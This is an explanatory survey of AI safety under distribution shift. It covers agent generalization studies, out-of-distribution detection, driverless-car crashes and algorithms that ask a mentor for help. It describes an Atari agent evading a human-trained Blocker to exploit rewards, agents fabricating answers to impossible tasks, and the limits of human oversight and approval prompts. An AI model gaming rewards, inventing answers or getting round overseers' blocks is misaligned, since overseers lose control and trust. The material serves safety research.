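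Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments (a web shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world) and tested them in all five. The two models gained an average of 51 and 41 points in the environment they had trained in, but only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the other four.

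Those small averages combine 28 improvements and 12 declines. The worst decline was in the web shop, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in the grid world. The grid world lists the available actions at every step and the shop doesn't, so Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. That would make the list a cue like the brake light. But the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score in the shop from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

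Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got less encouraging results with an 8-billion-parameter model. They used the same shop and household environments, a science laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed the wrong way can get stuck permanently. Training in one environment raised the success rate there by 20 to 61 points. In other environments, the success rate fell in 16 of 18 comparisons, with an average loss of about 6 points across all 18.

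The two studies got opposite results when they trained a model on household chores and tested it in the shop. The 7-billion-parameter model in the first study improved from 28.6 to 34.3, while the model in the second fell from 34.4 to 15.2. The models' different starting points probably explain some of this disagreement. The second model could do almost nothing in the shop at first, so Liu and colleagues gave it a short course of reinforcement learning there before training it on the chores. The chore training may then have erased the skill it had just learned. When they prepared the model by having it imitate recordings from the shop, the household and the laboratory, its shop score after the chores fell only from 38.3 to 30.5. But this preparation made its performance on Sokoban, which the recordings left out, more fragile.

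Liu and colleagues found two other ways to reduce the losses. One resembles domain randomization. In about half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details to the text, such as a monitor in the kitchen that shows a shopping page. This raised 11 of 15 scores in unfamiliar environments and lowered three.

The other was to have the model write out its reasoning before each action. A model trained on chores without this step still gained 51 points on them, but it succeeded in the shop only 1 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent for the version that reasoned. But models trained in the shop did better at Sokoban without the reasoning.

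Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the job largely the same and changed the tools. Their agent answered questions about places using a set of 12 tools, for example to look up a telephone number from a pair of coordinates. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on correct demonstrations and another by reinforcement learning. The table gives each copy's accuracy in percent. A range covers three tests, each with a different tool changed.

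| What changed | Trained on demonstrations | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 | 91 |
| A random code replaces a tool's name | 60–68 | 79–91 |
| A familiar tool's description forbids its old use | 41–57 | 64–74 |
| A tool reports that it is obsolete and names its successor | 49–65 | 89–90 |
| The questions and tools become medical | 59 | 88 |
| The tools depend on each other in the reverse order | 40 | 44 |

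Like ALVINN, the copy trained on demonstrations had no examples of things going wrong in its training data. When a tool returned a message that it was obsolete, this copy often continued as if the call had worked. The copy trained by reinforcement learning had dealt with its own errors during training and usually switched to the new tool.

Neither copy could handle the reversed order. In training, a name led to coordinates, coordinates to a telephone number, and a number to a name. The test reversed this chain. The new order was clear from the tool descriptions, but both copies often followed the old one.

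In all three studies, training helped much more under the conditions of training than elsewhere. The studies disagree about what happens elsewhere partly because they use different baselines. Lv and colleagues compare an agent with its own score before the tools changed, so a fall from 91 to 44 percent counts as a large loss. Xi and Liu compare a trained model with the same model before training. By that standard, reinforcement learning helped even with the reversed tools, because the untrained model scored only 20 percent on them. The studies also test different kinds of change. An agent that keeps its job but gets renamed tools can reuse most of what it learned, whereas one that moves from a grid world to a web shop faces new goals, actions and feedback at once.

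### Training on the test, or on the reasons

Lv and colleagues also gave their agents tasks that had become impossible because a necessary tool had failed and nothing could replace it. The right response was to say that the task couldn't be done. The untrained model did this in 12.2 percent of cases, and the copy trained on demonstrations did so in only 0.2 percent. The copy trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged the failure but then made up an answer. Every task in its training had a solution, so training had never rewarded it for declining.

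Adding disrupted examples to the demonstrations raised the refusal rate to 99.6 percent, but each kind of example helped mainly with the kind of disruption it showed. Examples of recovering from unexpected feedback, used alone, left the refusal rate at 1.7 percent. Examples of impossible tasks raised it to 99.2 percent but did little for an agent whose tool had become obsolete. Examples with renamed tools carried over somewhat better, since they also helped when the tools' order was reversed.

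Developers face the same difficulty when they train a model's conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models, which were tested on fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores, but the models did no better in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test required it to act in a dilemma rather than give advice. Training on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped.

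One explanation is underspecification. A model can do well on a narrow set of cases by recognising that kind of case, just as the CoinRun agents did well by running to the right. Giving good advice on many different dilemmas depends more on the reasons they have in common, so recognising the kind of case helps less.

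## Recognising unfamiliar conditions: detection methods and driverless cars, 2016 to 2026

The CoinRun agents ran past the coin and gave no sign that the level was unusual. Amodei and colleagues had asked for systems that can detect when they are performing badly. Researchers call this problem out-of-distribution detection and have mostly studied it in image classifiers. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Driverless cars also need to recognise unfamiliar conditions in traffic.

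### Confidence, disagreement and distance

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. Its last layer produces a number zᵢ for each category it knows, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The highest probability is the confidence, and a low value counts as a warning. Suppose the office robot's network classifies objects as spills, rubbish or furniture, and a black cat asleep on the floor gets scores of 4, 0 and 0. The network then reports a spill with 96 percent confidence. The three probabilities have to add up to 1, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

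Disagreement among an ensemble of networks can expose some of these errors. The developer trains perhaps five or ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights. They all fit the training data, but nothing makes them agree elsewhere. If one network gives a 95 percent chance of a spill and another gives 5 percent, the average is 50 percent, the same as if both had given 50. To tell the two cases apart, the developer uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for an even chance between two answers:

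disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of each network's H.

When the networks give opposite answers, the result is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. When both give each answer a 50% probability, it is 1 − 1 = 0, and the picture is probably of a familiar kind but ambiguous, such as a picture of a stain that may or may not be wet.

Distance methods ignore the answer and examine the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. For each category, the developer records the average feature list μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary. A new feature list f gets the lowest value, over all categories, of

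(f − μ) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)ᵀ.

Differences therefore count for more in features that normally vary little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a difference of 3 adds 2.25 in the first and 36 in the second.

### Confidence when the pictures get worse

A robot that acts on its confidence also needs that confidence to be calibrated, meaning it is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides every zᵢ by a number T that the developer chooses using held-out data. With T = 2, the robot's confidence that the cat is a spill falls from 96 to 79 percent.

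In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether such methods still work after a shift. They distorted the test images of two standard collections in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of strength. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, with T set on undistorted held-out data, worked well on slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose steeply on badly distorted ones.

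Ensembles of ten networks held up best under strong distortion, though five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the advantage doesn't come just from having more parameters. Even so, ensembles only slowed the decline. In a smaller experiment, Ovadia and colleagues showed images of letters to networks trained only on handwritten digits, and most methods gave confident answers. The method with the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits did best when the digits were heavily rotated or moved, so a developer who compared methods only on ordinary digits would have rejected it.

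### What no detector can learn

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended a 2022 conference paper on how much detection methods could improve. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest possible error as its training set grows, whichever familiar and unfamiliar distributions it faces. They proved that no algorithm can do this for all possible pairs of distributions.

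One obstacle is that normal and unfamiliar images can share features. Suppose a dark patch appears in 10 percent of normal images and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones. Accepting images with the patch causes fewer errors than flagging them if less than a sixth of all images are unfamiliar, and more errors if the share is higher. The training data contain no unfamiliar images, so a detector can't learn from them which rule is better.

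Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detecting unfamiliar inputs can remain impossible even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions share no inputs and the detector may use any rule. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of them.

Detection becomes possible if the designer knows that unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some distance τ from familiar ones. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the familiar region. Filling that region may take an enormous amount of data. If an input consists of ten measurements and the designer divides the range of each into ten steps, there are 10 billion combinations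 to cover.

Fang and colleagues also found an exact condition for the case where only finitely many training distributions are possible. Roughly, a single rule must come close to the lowest error on both the familiar data and every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. Pictures with clearly different subjects and styles can meet this condition. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers need different detectors for different settings.

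### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

These theorems allow for the worst possible shift, so ordinary shifts might be easier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, setting each detection threshold to accept 95 percent of normal images. On average, scores based on confidence also accepted more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar images. These scores did about as well as guessing on pictures of striped textures.

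Li and colleagues argue that the scores measure the wrong thing. Confidence is low when a network can't separate the categories it was trained on, which also happens with a familiar photograph of several objects. When one such photograph was paired with an unfamiliar image, the scores identified the unfamiliar one only about 60 percent of the time. Distance fails when training never required the network to learn the relevant features. A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs with much the same features as cats, and distance did barely better than chance at detecting the dogs.

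More training data can make disagreement between networks less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because networks that have seen more examples agree more closely, even about things they have never seen. Using larger networks trained on more varied images improves detection, but slowly. Adding an "anything else" category works only if its examples resemble what turns up later. In one experiment, the known categories were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of "anything else" were cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

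It is also unclear whether a system should flag everything new. A car that drives well in fog need not flag fog. Li and colleagues found that training a network to be uncertain about a collection of outside images reduced its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10 percent. For safety, it is more useful to detect when the system is about to make a mistake, and novelty is only indirect evidence of that.

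Work from 2026 supports the view that results depend heavily on the setting. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports benchmarks in which an older method, OpenMax, missed 23 percent of handwritten digits but 48 percent of photographs from a collection much closer to its training data. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) compared six methods on photographs of plant diseases and got more encouraging results. The best one fine-tuned the network using an energy score, which depends on the overall size of the values zᵢ as well as the differences between them. It detected unfamiliar images better than plain confidence did, without making the network less accurate on familiar ones.

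### Most alarms are false

A detector much better than these would still raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar scenes were rare. Suppose it catches 95 percent of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal ones, and that one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 scenes, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 normal ones. About 9 percent of its 1,094 alarms would be correct.

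The confidence scores in the 2025 tests flagged 5 percent of normal images and caught fewer than 40 percent of unfamiliar ones. If one scene in 1,000 were unfamiliar, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent or lower.

A car that checks one scene a second with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. Braking hard for each one would be dangerous, so designers have to make the car wait for more evidence or respond mildly at first, for example by slowing down.

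### A pedestrian in Tempe

In its 2019 report on the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's engineers had chosen to make the car wait before braking. The car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crosswalk. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 45 miles per hour and was more than 100 metres away. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

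The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Because the system raised many false alarms, Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The car had detected an object in good time but missed what was unfamiliar about it, and the delay then used up most of the time that remained. The changing labels could have served as a warning, much like disagreement in an ensemble, and the car could have slowed down without identifying the object.

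### Stopping and pulling over

A car that recognises trouble needs a fallback manoeuvre, the equivalent of a robot's backup policy. Stopping can itself be dangerous, because a car standing in a freeway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. A driver who approaches at 65 miles per hour, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs just over 100 metres to stop, and may not be able to see that far around a bend or in fog. On a city street, a stopped car can block a fire engine.

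Pulling over gets the car out of the way, but to do so the car has to move through surroundings it may have misunderstood. It could also ask a remote operator for help, if there is time.

A collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 showed that pulling over can be dangerous. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres.

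The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the collision for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact. It detected the collision but responded wrongly because it did not detect the person underneath. It should have stayed still. Cruise later lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly document.

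### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service in California. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, describes another car that had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

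The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets. It was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California. The cars could still use surface streets (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

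These accounts describe what the cars did, not what they perceived, so it is harder to tell here what the software missed. Some cars drove into work zones as if the road were open, which suggests that they did not recognise the work zones, but they may instead have detected the cones and chosen the wrong way around them.

In the other incident, the car must have detected the patrol vehicle if it was trying to pass it, but it seems not to have recognised that the vehicle was holding back traffic. The right response to a slow car is normally to overtake it if the next lane is free, but when a patrol car is holding back traffic, the right response is to stay behind it. This is concept shift, like the drawings on the architect's floor, and a detector that looks only for strange objects could easily miss it.

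People can get around the problem by supplying the warning themselves. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that new California rules let local officials use geofencing, an electronic boundary on the map, to limit driverless cars' access to an area during an emergency. This helps only with emergencies that officials already know about.

### A good average with dangerous exceptions

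Waymo's overall safety record is good. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its count includes crashes that were other people's fault and those in which somebody ran into a stopped Waymo.

The human figure includes an upward adjustment for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

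Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than expected of human drivers, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. The front-to-rear crashes include cases where another driver hits a Waymo from behind, so some of the remaining crashes may involve cars that stopped or slowed unexpectedly.

Cars with a record this good could still perform very poorly in rare conditions. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a confusing road closure, and on those miles the cars have injury crashes at 100 times the human rate. That would add only about 0.04 crashes per million miles to the overall rate. If the rate elsewhere were 0.67, the overall rate would be about 0.71, still 81 percent below the human rate. A car that enters a closure without hitting anything adds nothing to the crash count, however close it came to the workers.

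The overall rate is the right figure for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent on the streets where they already drive, but it can't show whether they are ready for a different kind of road. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them.

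## Asking for help when some errors are final, 2017 to 2026

Most mathematical guarantees about learning agents assume that an agent can make up for any mistake. This assumption holds in the ergodic environments that Moldovan and Abbeel described, when someone resets the agent after each episode, or when the harm from any one action is limited. The agent can then try everything and let many good steps outweigh a few bad ones. But a driverless car that hits someone can't make up for it by driving well afterwards.

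*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show why something has to replace this assumption. An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which. If it can learn only by acting, no algorithm can do better than guessing.

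### Why trying everything ends in disaster

Low regret is a demanding goal in such an environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even a much weaker goal is dangerous. They considered agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best still available from its current situation, so an agent can meet this standard even inside a trap.

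Suppose a robot passes an open fuse box every day. Touching the wires destroys the robot with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise does nothing. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the robot touches the wires 20 times, survives, and never touches them again.
2. Among the computable environments is one that behaves exactly like the real one until the 21st touch and then gives the maximum reward forever.
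3. The robot's observations are the same in both environments, so it behaves the same in both. In the second, it passes up the maximum reward every day, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.
4. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore touch the wires a 21st time. The same reasoning then requires a 22nd touch, and so on without end.
5. The robot is more likely than not to be destroyed by the 69th touch, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

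The proof covers any computable plan of fixed length that starts from a recognisable situation, as long as the situation keeps recurring. The robot avoids destruction only if the opportunity to destroy itself disappears, for example because somebody locks the fuse box. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it has no way left to destroy itself, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act to reach that state.

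Step 3 assumes that the real environment doesn't already offer nearly maximal reward forever. If it did, the robot would lose nothing by ignoring the wires. The theorem depends mostly on the requirement in step 2, which makes the robot take seriously the idea that the 21st touch leads to paradise, even though the first 20 did not. It doesn't apply if the designer can rule out such environments in advance. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He never tested it, so by this standard he was not asymptotically optimal.

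An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can also stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, the first of two actions always earns 0.5. The second either earns nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never earns anything, and the agent initially considers these two cases equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and earns nothing, the probability that the action never earns anything rises to 102/103. Another attempt would then have an expected score of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. If the action starts earning 1 at step 200, the agent will never find out, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable. The theorem is therefore a reason to choose a different goal, not proof that every curious agent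 destroys itself.

Mentee is a proposed agent that aims to perform as well as a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose actions for it. It explores only by handing control to the mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Its chance of handing over control falls to zero in the long run, and its expected reward ends up at least as high as the mentor's. Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten grid where a fifth of the squares held traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7 percent of steps and earned more than its mentor, while three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

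### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A person can also let the agent explore and stop it only when it is about to do something terrible. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to copy the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

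The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. The agents learned both games well without causing any catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents to enter the forbidden zone, including one agent that had previously earned rewards for doing so.

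Agents that lost points for catastrophes but were free to cause them never completely stopped causing them. Even after mastering Pong, an agent with a Blocker still attempted a catastrophe in about one episode in a hundred. The attempts ended when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take the action it rated highest. This suggests that the network kept forgetting the danger as it learned from safe play, so the Blocker has to stay on permanently.

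Road Runner was harder because the agent was not supposed to die on the first level, but it could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of that level than by playing the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to prevent this because the agent's search for reward had produced a distribution shift, leading to a situation that was probably unlike anything in the Blocker's training data.

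The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without any oversight.

They also estimated how much human time the method needs:

time = (seconds per label) × (frames per catastrophic attempt) × (attempts needed to train the Blocker).

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, attempts to enter it became so rare that the middle number rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, labelling would have taken about 110 days. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise, because the person has to wait for examples of danger. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

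Later methods require less work from people. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to recognise when they were stuck and call for a reset. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can find the first by checking the midpoint of a recording, then the midpoint of the half that contains it, and so on. A recording of 20,000 steps takes about 15 checks. On difficult object-handling tasks, the robots needed about 100 resets in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. But they called for help after the mistake, which is useful only if a person can undo it, for example by putting a fallen object back on the table.

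*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system for real robots that resembles the Blocker more closely. A second learned agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, with a person as the last resort.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Saunders and colleagues suggested that the person could take breaks while the agent was somewhere familiar. Plaut and colleagues turned a similar idea into an algorithm with a proof, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, which may contain traps, and nobody ever resets it. It never observes its reward and learns only from a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. At each step, the agent does the following:

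1. It predicts the mentor's action by choosing at random among candidate policies, favouring those that have predicted the mentor well.
2. It looks through the unfamiliar situations in which it has already asked for help, and finds the most similar one where the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even this situation is further away than a distance ε, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it.
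4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.

The agent also asks for help at a small share of steps, chosen at random, and lowers the weight of policies that would have given the wrong answer.

An old answer is useful in a new situation because of an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations s and s′,

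|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

If a doctor has shown the agent what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the assumption is that the same action carries nearly the same risk for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps between those sizes, the assumption fails when spots are compared by size alone, and the agent needs a measure that treats the two spots as very different.

The agent therefore makes few mistakes in familiar situations, and each one adds little risk. Suppose a single number describes each situation, L is 1, and the agent runs for a million steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem's settings give ε = 0.001. Covering the range of situations at that spacing takes about 1,000 questions, and the random checks take about 32,000 more. The checks limit the agent to about 32 wrong predictions. Each adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, or about 3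 percent in total. The agent can lose at most the reward for all million steps in a catastrophe, so its expected loss compared with the mentor is about 32,000 points. Over 100 million steps, the questions fall to about 1 percent of the steps, and the lost reward falls to about 1 percent of the maximum reward.

If describing a situation takes n numbers, the lost reward and the number of questions both grow roughly as

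T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where T is the number of steps. This is always slower than T, but with ten numbers it is only slightly slower. By the same rough calculation, the agent would ask on about half of its first million steps, and would need 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the share down to 1 percent. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

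The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but their policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as one with a finite VC dimension. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had shown what can happen without such a limit. Suppose the range of situations is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. The mentor knows them all and so runs no risk, but an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps must guess in at least 9,000 sections. With L = 1, each wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

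An agent that learns only by predicting its mentor cannot discover a better policy than the mentor's. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, let the agent maximise reward but made it pessimistic. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible, where L here is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. If its expected score falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions.

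Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also proved that its reward-seeking part will not be the first to cause any event that a sufficiently simple program could recognise. For instance, if no mentor has ever cut the power to a building, the agent should not be the first to do so. However, the mentor's share of the steps falls slowly. With γ = 0.99, the schedule in the theorem has the mentor acting on about 70 percent of steps around the millionth step.

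The agent is also an ideal that no computer could run exactly. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives a condition under which a learned approximation makes the same decision about whether to hand over. The ideal agent's expected score must differ from the threshold by more than (L + 1)b + ζ, where b bounds the prediction error and ζ the planning error. With L = 99 and b = 0.01, the first term alone is 1. A larger L makes the agent more cautious but also makes its decisions more sensitive to prediction errors.

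### Abstaining when nobody can help

An agent with no mentor to ask may still be able to abstain. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) studied an agent whose existing policy works in familiar conditions. For each new input, the agent either abstains, which earns 0, or uses the policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, so the possible loss grows as inputs become less familiar.

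An agent can't learn safely if every input is too unfamiliar. Suppose all the inputs in a run of T steps are at distance T from the familiar one. In one world, the policy earns 1 every time, and in another it earns 1 − LT. The agent can't tell which world it is in without using the policy. With T = 1,000 and L = 1, using the policy once in the bad world loses 999 points, while never using it in the good world gives up 1,000. Either loss is about as large as the most the agent could have earned in the whole run.

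When inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm makes the average loss per step shrink towards zero. It abstains when an input is further than ln T from the familiar one, where T is the number of steps. Within that distance, it divides the inputs into small regions and uses the policy in each until the results show that this is harmful. For a million steps, the distance limit is about 14, so with L = 1 no single attempt loses much more than 13 points.

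The algorithm allows mistakes of that size, which the agent can make up for over a long enough run, but it doesn't protect against a trap close to familiar conditions. It also requires that abstaining be safe, as it is when a program declines to read an X-ray but not when a car is in a freeway lane.

### An agent that asked too late

These proofs assume that the agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a trained network can do this in CoinRun (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024). Their agent was trained in a similar way to Langosco and colleagues' agents and also ran past misplaced coins. It could ask for help from a mentor, a second network trained with the coin in different places. The researchers tested each way of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels.

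The agent first asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. Each of five measures of uncertainty worked better than no help, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it passed the coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random times worked significantly better than all five, probably because some of the help came early enough. An anomaly detector run on the agent's internal features did about as well as random asking, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

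To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide whether the agent or the mentor should act. The program given the game's images called the mentor on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal features called the mentor more often when the coin was absent, and seemed to respond to ledges rather than the coin. The agent's network had apparently not learned to represent the coin, which fits the earlier finding that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's value estimates. If so, no measure of uncertainty based on those features could have detected that the coin was in the wrong place.

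A larger study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods in 19 environments, with agents that had not worked with the mentor during training. No method was consistently best, and all fell far short of the best possible results. Both studies used simulated mentors that answered immediately, so working with people would probably be harder.

### How good the mentor has to be

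An agent that matches its mentor will also match the mentor's mistakes. If a mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the chance over 10,000 steps is about 63 percent, and Plaut and colleagues' guarantee allows the agent nearly the same risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use an agent at all. This rule is sensible but hard to apply when nobody knows how often the mentor errs. In Road Runner, a few wrong labels were enough to make the Blocker much less reliable.

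People are also slow: Saunders and colleagues assumed that a person needs at least a tenth of a second per decision, and they had to slow the games down. Traffic can't be slowed, and the Uber car in Tempe left its distracted operator about a second to act. Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent could sometimes hold back a suspicious action until a person has time to judge it, but like abstaining, this works only where waiting is safe.

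A person may also fail to foresee the harm. Cohen and colleagues accept that blocking, which interferes less with the agent, is better than their own method if the mentor can recognise every risky action. But they expect that in complex environments some dangerous sequences of actions will be too unfamiliar for a person to recognise, even though that person would never take them. A surgeon who keeps to an established technique avoids many dangers without being able to list them. The mentor therefore needs less foresight to say what they would do than to judge whether the agent's own plan is safe.

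This protection covers only the steps that the mentor controls or the agent copies. Mentee can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward on its own, and Cohen and colleagues claim only that its exploration is safe. Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. In Pong, the error that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the ball gets past the paddle, so a person would need to be good at the game to prevent lost points. Approval prompts, which ask a user to accept or reject a language-model agent's next command, also depend on the user recognising harm in advance.

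## Language-model agents on real computer systems, 2023 to 2026

Language models are trained on text about deleted databases, leaked passwords and payments to the wrong account, so they start with general knowledge of danger that most agents lacked in 2016. From 2023, developers gave these models command lines, browsers and access to company software, so the models' mistakes could damage systems that people depend on.

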